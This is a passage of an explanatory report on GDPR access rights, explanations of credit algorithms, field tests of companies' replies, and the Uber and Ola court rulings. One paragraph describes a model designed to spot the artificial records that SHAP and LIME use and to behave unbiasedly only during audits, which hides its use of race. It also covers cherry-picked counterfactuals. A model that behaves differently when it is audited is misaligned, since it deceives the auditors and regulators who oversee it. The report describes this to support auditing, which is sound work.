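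Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many reported conflicts arise because the methods calculate different quantities, as happened with Jonas's 40, 60 and one half. A controller that sends contributions should therefore also disclose the starting point and whether the figures explain the score or the decision. Without these details, Jonas can't interpret the numbers and nobody else can reproduce them.

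An explanation can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that models of different types can make matching predictions but produce different explanations. If Jonas's bank replaced its model with one of a different type, he might get the same refusal for different reasons. Both sets of reasons could be accurate, because the two models may use his data differently.

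### Choosing a flattering explanation

If several explanations are valid, a controller can send the one that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan. Her lender tells her, correctly, that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender doesn't tell her this, although it involves only one change and the lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes.

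The team tested whether an auditor could catch such a lender. They trained a model on census data and generated counterfactuals with DiCE, a program that, in the version they used, swaps in values from other people's records until the result changes. The simulated provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes, but it avoided any that involved sex, relationship or marital status. Even with the model, the code and the random settings, the auditor found nothing when checking ten people. Among 100 people, eight explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed.

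Detection became harder when the auditor did not know the random settings. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 pairs, the run that hid the sensitive features needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, so an auditor would have mistaken it for the unrestricted run. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible under almost all realistic conditions for people who have only the explanations. Applicants who pool their letters, in the spirit of Rodotà's collective access, would still have only the explanations.

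SHAP explanations can be manipulated in another way, by changing how the data are grouped. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained boosted trees on census records from Virginia and changed only how the explanation program grouped people's ages. For one person, sorting age into twelve bands moved it from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. In a second dataset, on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the apparent importance of race to nearly zero. Because 98% of the explanations still matched the model's decisions, an auditor who checked only for that match would have found no problem.

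A dishonest controller can also tamper with the model. SHAP and LIME work by feeding the model artificial records, which often don't resemble any real person. The controller can design the model to detect these records and produce unbiased outputs only during the test. On one such model, designed to conceal its use of race, SHAP ranked race first in only 4% of explanations and an irrelevant decoy feature first in 87%. The method that *Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes ranked race first in 90.5%. But this model was designed to fool SHAP, and the proposed method may not withstand an attack aimed at it.

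According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), this kind of deception remains possible as long as auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. Applicants can't inspect the model, but a supervisory authority could if it asked for the model and the program that generated the explanations, as well as the letter the applicant received.

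### What people do with an explanation

An honest explanation is useful only if its reader can act on it. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do so, in a study of 8,860 adults for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Each participant saw five fictional credit decisions, imagined being the applicant and either accepted or challenged each one. They earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals: one relied on a debt-collection record that the applicant did not have, one gave too much weight to a single factor, and one ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

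The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The first group saw all the data available to the algorithm. The second saw only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. The third saw a combination of the two, and the fourth saw that combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the first group's share of correct answers and, for each other group, the difference from that share in percentage points.

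| | All the data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge an error | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm were worse at noticing that its reasoning was bad, and they felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suspect that readers who are given a rule check whether the lender followed it, not whether the rule makes sense, but the experiment was not designed to test that theory. It also had no group without any explanation and none with a counterfactual, and a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own predictions. Real applicants have more at stake and can take the letter to a debt adviser. Still,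 the result for wrong data is encouraging for ordinary access requests, because more than nine in ten people in every group spotted the false entry, including those who saw only data.

Counterfactual explanations have a simple form, but in a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants understood them significantly less well than feature-based explanations. Six participants nevertheless praised the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read.

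People may also read too much into counterfactual explanations. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €1,000 more in her account. She will assume that €1,500 more would also be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such inferences can fail for complex models, in which a higher balance does not always help and a small change in another input can undo the effect. A counterfactual also does not bind the bank, which may have a new model by the time she has saved the money.

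She may also be unable to make the change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gave 41 people 34 credit refusals each, tailored to preferences they had shown in an earlier session, and found that individuals had their own limits on how much change they would accept. A program that minimises mathematical distance does not account for these limits. Some applicants could not get approved whatever changes they accepted. In tests on home-equity credit data, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) estimated that, in the best case, a lender using a simple statistical model could highlight a useful factor for 56.1% of the people it refused.

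### The case for models that need no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding most of these problems by using models that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would be the model. If it is right for 90% of applicants, it misleads the other 10%, and nobody can tell an applicant which group they are in.

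This is a strong objection to LIME and other methods that put a simpler model in place of the real one. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can verify by running it once. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, including that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest one for the person to make.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and previous offences performed about as well on data from a Florida county. She also calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error.

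Schwartz and colleagues found that a readable model predicted loan defaults slightly better than boosted trees, which are hard to read, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. They trained three models on older loans from the American platform Lending Club and tested them on newer ones. They compared the models by AUC, a common measure of accuracy that gives the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). An explainable boosting machine scored 0.674, boosted trees 0.669 and conventional logistic regression 0.665. The explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves up, so a reader can inspect each one. But this was one dataset, and the team had not tuned the boosted trees extensively.

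Other results favour the black box. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained three to five AUC points on credit data, though the benchmark predates the explainable boosting machine. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached 0.917 and a readable model 0.900. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose most where many features interact. Jonas's case is a small example, because no card with fixed deductions can reproduce his four scores. The loss from using a readable model in credit scoring therefore seems to range from nothing to a few points, and a lender has to measure it on its own data. Even one point may be worth a lot of money to a large lender, and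 a better model also approves some people who would otherwise have been refused.

Readable models can also fail to help their readers. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the curves for pairs of features are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Schwartz and colleagues' model, for example, treated people with high salaries and small loans as riskier than people with low salaries and large loans. Adding nine such pairs improved one measure of performance by at most 0.4%, so leaving them out made little difference. The British participants who were worst at spotting bad reasoning had read an exact rule from a simple decision tree. Readability probably helps regulators, advisers and the bank's own staff more than it helps the applicant.

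Confidentiality is the harder objection. Rudin concedes that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could calculate the predictions themselves, and she sees policy as the only solution. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that explanations of black boxes can also reveal proprietary details to competitors. SCHUFA's new score suggests that a credit bureau can disclose its criteria and stay in business, although the formula of a firm with a smaller database might be easier to replace.

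Companies also fear that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that in a well-designed system, people who raise their scores should also become better borrowers. Jonas could gain 50 points by not telling the bank about his move, but that would make him no more likely to repay. Rudin would presumably want the bank to stop scoring moves for that reason, but the bank might reply that they predict defaults well as long as people report them honestly.

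Rudin proposes two rules for consequential decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. On the Lending Club figures, this would rule out the boosted trees, but a gap like 0.917 to 0.900 would allow the black box. The milder rule would only require organisations to report the accuracy of a readable alternative, so they would have to build one. The GDPR contains neither rule. As Hinns and colleagues point out, it pushes controllers to explain their decisions but does not restrict the type of model they use.

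## What happened when researchers and regulators tested companies' replies

For about ten years, research teams have tested how controllers handle access requests by sending real ones and grading the replies. They mostly measured whether a reply came, how long it took and how much of the data it contained. Few asked about profiling, so the tests are better evidence of whether Leila would get her data than of whether her bank would explain its model.

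### Field studies since 2017

For *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018), Ausloos and Dewitte wrote from Belgium to about 60 online services in the first half of 2017, a year before the GDPR took effect. They sent reminders at least once a month and stopped after five months. They judged whether each reply was complete by comparing it with the data they had entered when registering and the trackers a browser tool had detected on the service's website. No service sent a complete answer straight away. Some deleted the account when asked only for access. One employee told the requester to get a subpoena, and another explained the delay by saying, "I can't manage to motivate the developers".

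*Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) reports on 106 requests that two of the researchers and five volunteers sent, mostly to Dutch organisations and again under the older law. In their standard letter, they asked for the data, the purposes, the source and the recipients, but not for the logic of any automated processing. Comparing the replies exposed failures that a lone requester would have missed. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport sent four participants the same letter, saying it held no data on them. One had asked about a particular flight, and another had asked about Wi-Fi tracking and supplied their phone's identifier. When the team queried this, the airport conceded that it kept luggage and boarding-pass data, but only for a few days.

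A second letter often helped. The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, told one participant that it used none of her data. She pointed out that, according to its website, it processes the work and income history of every employee in the country, and it then sent her many pages of records. Participants sent 13 such follow-ups and almost always got an individual answer, while only three of the 16 first letters that asked for something specific got one.

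Urban, Tatang and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, tested companies that most people have never heard of. They used a program to browse the web and build an artificial profile, then wrote to 38 companies that had tracked it, enclosing the identifiers from their cookies. They did this in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and again in September. They asked about profiling, but only nine companies answered that question in the first round. The researchers judged six answers detailed enough to count as meaningful information about the logic of the processing. One company denied profiling although its privacy policy mentioned it.

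In the undercover study *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann created fake users in 225 apps popular in Germany and asked the vendors for the users' data in 2015, 2018 and 2019. They accepted a reply if it contained the data or gave a credible reason why the vendor no longer had it, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020). Between 7% and 13% of the replies contained deceptive or misleading statements. Over the four years, 27% of the user accounts vanished, mostly without proper notice of what would happen to the data.

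The largest recent test was in the United States. Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, used the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents a similar right and gives businesses 45 days to answer. One researcher sent requests in their own name to 454 data brokers, companies that collect and sell data about people who are not their customers.

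The table gives the main results. Percentages refer to all controllers or requests unless the cell says otherwise.

| Study | Recipients | Answered in time | Quality of the replies | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ausloos and Dewitte | about 60 online services | about 47%, within 30 days | 33% of replies sufficient | 26% |
| Mahieu and colleagues | 106 requests, mostly Dutch | about half, within four weeks | 22% answered every question | about 20% |
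| Urban and colleagues, first round | 38 advertising and tracking companies | 55%, within a month | 34% sent a copy of the data in time | 11% by the deadline |
| Kröger and colleagues | 225 apps | – | 53% acceptable in 2018, 41% in 2019 | 19–26%, including unreachable vendors |
| van Kempen and colleagues | 454 data brokers | 51.5%, within 45 days | 22 brokers sent any data | 43% |

In each of the four studies with a figure for punctuality, about half the requests got an answer in time, although the recipients ranged from Dutch municipalities to Californian data brokers. The similarity is probably a coincidence. Dewitte and Ausloos (2024), in *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice*, describe the field studies as disparate and hard to compare, and the table can't show whether companies have improved. The app study is better evidence of change because the researchers contacted the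 same vendors again. They had expected the GDPR to help, but the share of acceptable replies fell by 12 percentage points in a year.

Popular websites reply faster. For *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat*, Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020) wrote to 341 controllers, nearly all among the most visited sites in their category. Of those that dealt with the request, 88.6% met the deadline, and the average reply took 16.4 days, but the team could not get the data from 36% of the sites.

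A punctual reply may also contain nothing useful. Most of the brokers that answered van Kempen and colleagues said they held no data on the researcher. This could be true, though the team couldn't check it, and Californian law also lets brokers leave out public information. Of the 22 that sent any information, five returned details probably copied from the request, and three listed only categories of data.

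For *Human-GDPR Interaction* (2022), Bowyer, Holt and colleagues followed ten people who each sent four or five requests for their data, then went through the replies with them. The participants had hoped to find out what companies did with their data, or to use it themselves, but mostly managed neither. They ended up feeling no more powerful and trusting companies less, although the more transparent companies gained their trust. The sample was too small to estimate a compliance rate. *Generating Practices* (Petelka, Oreglia and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that the difficulties lowered people's opinion of data protection policies.

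### Where a request goes wrong

The simplest failure is not answering the request. Of the 195 brokers that never answered van Kempen and colleagues, 69 had confirmed receiving the request. Brokers that took requests through an online form answered 71.5% of them, while those that took requests by e-mail answered 42.4%. Perhaps companies that have built a form have also made somebody responsible for the requests sent through it. The problem affects credit scoring too, since two of the three big American credit agencies did not reply.

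A controller may read an access request too narrowly. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Failure to respond fully to an access request* describes a person who asked for "any information you keep about me" and quoted the reference numbers of two planning applications. The controller treated this as a request for the two files and left out what it had recorded after refusing permission. The regulator found a breach because the general wording also covered everything before and after the applications. Requesters often add details to be helpful, and it is sensible to state that the details do not limit the request.

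Large online services usually avoid these problems by offering a download tool, but many then treat the resulting data export as the whole reply. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, compared exports from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp in November 2018 with those in November 2023. They used two people's real accounts, the oldest dating from 2006. Speed was no longer a problem, as Google delivered within a day and Apple, the slowest, within a week. But none of the seven met every requirement. Microsoft did worst, giving only one of the two users a file, which contained nothing about the account or e-mails.

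An export falls short because someone at the company decides in advance which types of records the tool will copy, and everyone gets the same types. The tool can't answer questions, and it may leave out the information that Article 15 requires alongside the data. For example, Apple's privacy policy mentions sharing data with other parties, but neither user's export contained anything about it. Privacy International has used this kind of accompanying information to find out which outside companies a firm gets additional data from.

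Users can hardly tell what a company has left out of an export. Pöhn and Gruschka could, but only because they had two exports from the same accounts, made five years apart. Amazon's 2023 export had 44 new files with old content, some of it from 2012, which should also have been in the 2018 export. Apple's later export had new folders with data going back to 2011.

The next obstacle is the data's form. One of the advertising companies sent Urban and colleagues a table whose columns were named c1 to c36. Another reply read "Your hashed IP address: Ubuntu", though Ubuntu is an operating system. Such files probably come straight from a database, where engineers can give a column any name as long as they have a list of what the names mean. Without that list, a requester can't tell whether the number 7 in column c12 is a count of visits or a prediction about their income. Readable data can also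 be hard to use because there is so much of it. One user's Amazon export contained 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page to navigate them. A company could provide a main page and a list of what the columns mean at very little cost.

Some replies do include inferred data, which are often wrong in ways that only the person concerned is likely to notice. Amazon's shopping profiles of Pöhn and Gruschka's two users both contained the words "female" and "shoes", though one of the users is a man. LinkedIn had inferred details such as gender and date of birth. One company had listed Urban and colleagues' browsing program under "Parenting - Millennial Mom". Two Californian brokers had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

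Omissions are harder to measure, because requesters can't list inferences they have never seen. Researchers usually compare the reply with the company's privacy policy. All but one of the advertising companies that sent data to Urban and colleagues omitted some types of data that their own policies listed as data they might collect. Facebook's policy covers mouse movements and nearby devices, and Pöhn and Gruschka could not find all the listed data in their exports. A policy describes what a company may collect from anyone, so a gap doesn't prove that the company withheld data from a particular person, but it does allow that person to ask a precise question in a second letter.

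Finally, many controllers send general text where the law requires specific information. The sock retailer Happy Socks told one of Mahieu and colleagues' participants that it had his name and address, but did not state them. The insurer OHRA took 69 days and two reminders to send a list with entries such as "medical data". When the question concerns an algorithm, the general text usually comes from the privacy policy. Suppose a video service writes that it uses "your activity to personalise recommendations". This is true of every customer, so it doesn't explain why any one of them gets particular recommendations. KSV1870's list of variables had the same problem.

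### Checking who is asking

A controller that sends personal data to the wrong person causes a data breach. James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested this risk in *GDPArrrrr* (2019) by sending requests in Knerr's name, with her consent, to more than 150 businesses. Many had inadequate safeguards, and the pair obtained information ranging from public records to a Social Security number and account passwords. An impostor needs a few facts about the victim and a company anxious to meet its deadline, but no technical skill.

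Other teams also found weak identity checks. Herrmann and Lindemann (2016) estimated that about 20% of the website owners they tested would have given a user's data to an impostor. Around three-quarters of the app vendors in the later study did not check who was asking, and one sent the researchers sensitive data about somebody else. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, cites a study in which 58 of 334 popular websites did not authenticate requests. Bufalieri and colleagues found that almost half of the controllers that handled their request checked identity or sent data in ways that could compromise users' privacy.

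Stricter identity checks can also harm the people making requests. Of the brokers that van Kempen and colleagues contacted, 45 wanted sensitive details such as a government ID, a selfie or a Social Security number. Six asked for the full Social Security number, and four of those never replied, so the researcher had given them a number that identity thieves can use and received nothing in return. One broker with no record of the researcher wrote, about the name and e-mail address in the request, that "we never had this information until receiving it in your email". Another set a multiple-choice quiz that included the researcher's exact current address among the options, which showed that it held data on them, but it then did not answer the request.

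Some identity checks don't establish that the data belongs to the requester. In the first round of Urban and colleagues' study, six companies required an identity card and four a signed affidavit, although they knew the user only as a number in a cookie. None of those asking for a card explained how it would prove whose cookie it was. Two companies demanded both documents and then reported that they had no data. Eight started counting the one-month deadline for replying only once they had all the paperwork, although the requester could not have known in advance what they would want. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that their identity checks also sometimes involved excessive or unnecessary personal data.

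For people with an account, logging in is a fairly good way to show that a request is legitimate. All seven services in Pöhn and Gruschka's study relied on the user's login, and several added a second factor such as a code. This proves control of the account, which is what matters, and gives the company no new information. A spouse who knows the password can also get in, but could already read much of the account.

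Credit bureaus and data brokers find it harder to verify a requester's identity because the people in their files usually have no account. The two brokers that sent van Kempen and colleagues the most sensitive data used the post. One mailed a credit report to the researcher's home address, and the other mailed a printed link there for downloading car insurance records. An impostor would have had to intercept the letter. This method depends on the address being right, and it can't correct what is in the file. The insurance records, for example, included seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

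A controller should therefore ask for proof that fits the data it holds: a login for account data, control of the browser for cookie data, and a letter to a known address for a credit file. Refusing everyone who can't produce a passport protects the controller more than the people whose data it holds. Article 12(6) also supports fitting the proof to the data, since it lets a controller ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity.

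### What replies cost

Controllers object that answering access requests takes staff time. Someone has to find the person's data in systems not designed for this, remove other people's details and explain what remains. Several services told Ausloos and Dewitte that extracting the data was difficult or impossible. The research firm Gartner, using a survey of companies, put the average cost of answering one request manually at about $1,400 in 2020.

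Sending a request takes much less work than answering one. Van Kempen and colleagues' researcher spent an average of 79 seconds on each request, or just under ten hours on all 454. Manual replies to all of them would have cost the brokers about $636,000 at Gartner's average. The actual cost was surely lower, because most of the brokers that answered had no data to compile, and half of them replied within six days. But the imbalance explains why some organisations told Mahieu and colleagues that campaigns of coordinated requests felt like a "distributed denial of service attack", in which many computers overload a website. AI tools that write requests could increase the number of requests.

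Companies in these studies received few requests, though. *SoK* cites interviews in which some large companies reported fewer than 100 a year, which would cost less than $140,000 at Gartner's average. A few had only four or five employees with the access needed to answer. Some organisations, including a university with over 20,000 students and a network operator with about two million customers, told Mahieu and colleagues that they had never received a request before. Low numbers also keep the cost of each reply high, because a company that gets two requests a year has little reason to build a system for them.

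Automation is the obvious remedy for slow and poor replies, although the exports from download tools have the gaps described above. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, found that websites that still compiled the data by hand took longer to reply, and Kröger and colleagues expect poor results for as long as vendors process e-mailed requests by hand. A download tool costs money to build, but each further copy costs almost nothing. The tool also repeats its omissions for every user. A company would do best to automate the copy of the data and keep a person to answer questions about it, especially about how a system reached a result, though this would save less money than full automation.

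### The regulators' own check

The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that 30 European data protection authorities jointly examined the right of access at 1,185 controllers in 2024. According to the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action 2024* (2025), eleven authorities opened formal investigations and the rest gathered facts.

The results appear much better than those of the field studies. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance among the controllers that responded as average to high (EDPB, 2025). Large organisations and those that received many requests tended to do better than small ones. The authorities also found familiar problems, including missing internal procedures, excessive demands for identity documents and controllers that used exceptions to refuse requests automatically.

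Part of the difference probably comes from the method. The authorities relied heavily on questionnaires, in which controllers described their own procedures to the body that can fine them. The EDPS's *Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025) also drew on a survey of EU institutions, together with complaints. A company may have an excellent written procedure that its customer service staff have never read, or it may report in good faith that its data export is complete when it isn't. Surveys also leave out controllers that don't respond, whereas in the field studies not replying was one of the most common failures.

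Some of the field studies have the opposite bias, because researchers picked industries such as advertising and data brokerage where they had reason to expect problems. Researchers also can't see inside a company, while an authority can demand its records and check whether a reply was complete. In the best test, an authority would send requests under ordinary names, as Kröger and colleagues did, and then inspect the systems of the companies that answered.

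California law requires data brokers to publish how many requests they received, granted and denied, and the mean and median number of days they took to respond. *Privacy Without Remedy* used these figures in a 2026 assessment that covered the websites of all 522 registered brokers and the request process at a sample of 250. The brokers' figures are self-reported too, but outsiders can at least compare them with their own tests. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish anything similar.

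In Europe, a requester who is dissatisfied with a company's reply has to complain. In January 2019, noyb filed ten complaints with the Austrian data protection authority against eight streaming services, including Netflix, Spotify and YouTube. According to noyb, none of the eight had answered fully and two had not answered at all. The larger services had automated systems for requests, but these also left out required information. YouTube's reply had been due within a month, but the decision ordering it to give the user the missing information took more than five years.

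## Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

Someone who gets a poor reply to an access request can also go to court. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola did so in Amsterdam, because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands. Nearly all of them worked in Britain, and one in Portugal. They had the backing of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain and pool their data.

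CK, the Austrian phone customer, encountered an algorithm once, but drivers work all day under several, which offer them trips, set fares, check for fraud and can lock them out of the app. When the union began crowdfunding its case in July 2020, it said that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers with entries such as "negative attitude" and "late arrival/missed ETA". According to Fortune (2020), the union had helped hundreds of drivers request their data over several years, and complained that Uber always blocked the process and rejected any collective approach. Uber told the Guardian that its privacy team worked hard to provide the data people asked for.

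*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that some drivers wanted the data to prove that Uber and Ola were their employers, and that close control by an algorithm would be good evidence of this. In February 2021, Britain's Supreme Court decided that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. But Social Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers* points out that without data, drivers cannot determine how much they earn or how the company uses their time.

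Four other drivers, from London, Birmingham and Lisbon, wanted to know why they had lost their work. Uber had closed their accounts for "fraudulent activity", which they denied and which nobody had reported to the police. ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm* reports the union's allegation that Uber showed them no evidence and allowed no appeal.

### The rulings of March 2021

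On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases: one about Uber's data, one about Ola's data and one about the closed accounts. In each case, the drivers wanted their data and an explanation of the logic behind decisions they considered solely automated.

According to SCC Online's *Amsterdam Court*, ten drivers in the first case asked Uber for all their data, including the driver profile with its staff notes, "tags" and "reports". The court rejected most of this claim, including the request for the notes, tags and reports, but gave Uber two months to hand over passengers' individual ratings in anonymised form, according to DP Tribune. Drivers had previously seen only their average rating over the last 500 trips. Two drivers also won access to the data behind Uber's accusations of fraud.

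In its statement *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*, the ADCU union welcomed these orders but objected that the court expected drivers to specify which data they wanted. That demand is reasonable when a person knows what a company holds, but much harder to meet when the person is asking in order to find out. The court also let Uber blur the start and end points of trips to protect passengers, which Worker Info Exchange feared would prevent drivers from checking their fares.

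Uber did not have to explain how it matches drivers with passengers, because the court thought the drivers had not adequately shown that matching affected them significantly.

Ola's drivers did somewhat better. Eurofound reports that the company had to give them anonymised ratings and the data from which it inferred their "earnings profile" and "fraud probability score". It also had to disclose how it processed their data in Guardian, a machine-learning system that looks for irregular trips. But the court did not order Ola to explain the logic of the earnings profile, the detection of irregularities or the allocation of trips. It accepted that these systems had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but did not find the effect significant enough to require an explanation.

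One Ola system did meet the test. It automatically deducted money from a driver's earnings if it classed a trip as invalid. The court considered this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the deduction and check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time any court in Europe had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation, which the CJEU also recognised four years later.

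Deductions differ from trip allocation partly because drivers can see them more easily. A deduction has a date and an amount, but a driver who doesn't get a particular trip loses little and may never know about it. Thousands of these allocation decisions largely determine a driver's income for the year, and a test that looks at decisions one by one can easily miss their combined effect.

In the third case, Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud. According to De Clercq, Uber said that a specialised team then investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and according to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers had not contested Uber's. The court therefore found that humans had taken the decisions and that Uber owed no explanation.

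A few weeks earlier, on 24 February 2021 (Zwenneblog, 2022), the same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case on dismissed drivers. Uber did not appear, so the court gave a default judgment, which declared Uber's decisions solely automated. Uber had to reinstate the drivers and pay €3,536.89 in costs, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). In both cases the court accepted an account that nobody had disputed, so neither result is good evidence of what happened inside Uber.

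### Why Uber's human reviewers did not count

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled in their favour in three linked judgments. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses all three.

The appeal court first held that Article 15(1)(h) requires an explanation only for solely automated decisions. It conceded that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated ones, but relied on the English and French versions to reject that reading. Metikoš is not convinced, because the words "at least in those cases" are as ambiguous in English and French as in Dutch. He notes that Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. On the Dutch court's reading, the four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed could get an explanation only if Uber's reviewers had played no meaningful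 part in the decision.

European guidelines say that human involvement must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after receiving a fraud signal. The court found nothing to show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had contacted the drivers in person or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

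The court therefore looked at what the reviewers did, not just whether a review team existed. This makes sense, because a reviewer who has only the system's flag and the data behind it often cannot discover that the flag is wrong. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long detour to raise the fare, but the police had closed the road. A reviewer in Kraków who looks at the map will see the same detour, and can learn about the closure only by asking the driver.

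The ruling also shifted the burden of proof. In 2021, the drivers lost because they did not dispute an internal procedure they had never seen. On appeal, Uber had to support its description with evidence, which only Uber could have. The rate at which the Kraków team rejected flags would be useful to know, since a team that always agrees with the software adds little, whatever its instructions. But the law does not require a conversation in every case, and a company that documents its reviews well could still persuade a court that humans decide, in which case it would owe no explanation on the narrow reading.

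Three of the four drivers won. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the fourth lost because Uber had already given that driver enough information about why its system had raised the flag.

### Matching, pricing and fraud scores on appeal

The appeal court also reversed the lower court's decision on systems that affect every driver, not only those suspected of fraud. Uber's "batched matching" pairs waiting drivers and passengers in groups, and its "upfront pricing" fixes the fare before the trip. The table compares the duties to explain after each ruling.

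| System | District Court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: closing accounts for fraud | None, because humans decided | Explanation for three of four drivers |
| Uber: matching | None, because drivers had not shown a significant effect | Explanation |
| Uber: upfront pricing | No order to explain | Explanation |
| Ola: fraud probability score | Underlying data only | Explanation of its use in automated decisions |
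| Ola: earnings profile | Underlying data only | Explanation of its use in automated decisions |

The court limited the duty to solely automated decisions with significant effects, so its orders imply that matching and pricing can be such decisions. This matters more to most drivers than the ruling on closed accounts. It also matters beyond access, because the ban in Article 22 applies to the same decisions.

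The court required the companies to disclose the factors they took into account and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", and the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš concludes that the companies must explain the decision itself as well as how the system works in general. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued that only the general explanation was required.

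These two requirements may conflict. In an invented example, Uber might tell a driver that cancelled trips make up 40% of its fraud score and detours 25%. That would satisfy a demand for aggregate weights, but the driver still wouldn't know whether five cancellations last month or one detour in March led Uber to close the account. To answer the accusation, the driver would have to find the particular trips in the copy of the data and combine them with the weights.

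### Trade secrets and the charge of abuse

Uber and Ola argued that explanations would damage their trade secrets. Dutch law allows a controller to refuse access when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The appeal court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could supply part of the information and still protect their secrets. In its later ruling on CK's case, the CJEU also required a case-by-case assessment.

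Revealing how a fraud detector works is risky, because a driver who knows the exact length at which a detour triggers a flag can stay just below it. Factors and aggregate weights reveal less than thresholds do, so the court's formula is a sensible compromise for drivers in general. It is less satisfactory for a driver who has already lost their account, because the details that would help a cheat are often the ones an innocent driver needs for their defence. The appeal court also let the companies decide, at first, which part of the information to release.

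Uber also argued that the drivers were abusing their data protection rights by requesting data collectively. The District Court rejected this in 2021. According to the ADCU, the court also confirmed that unions and groups such as Worker Info Exchange may set up a data trust, a body that manages pooled data on workers' behalf. Uber's claim that drivers from Britain and Portugal could not sue in Amsterdam failed as well. The appeal court granted most of the requests, so the abuse argument did not block them there either.

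If collective requests were abusive, the collective use of access that Rodotà wanted would have no legal basis. Each driver would receive their own data first and then decide whether to share it with the planned data trust.

### €4,000 a day

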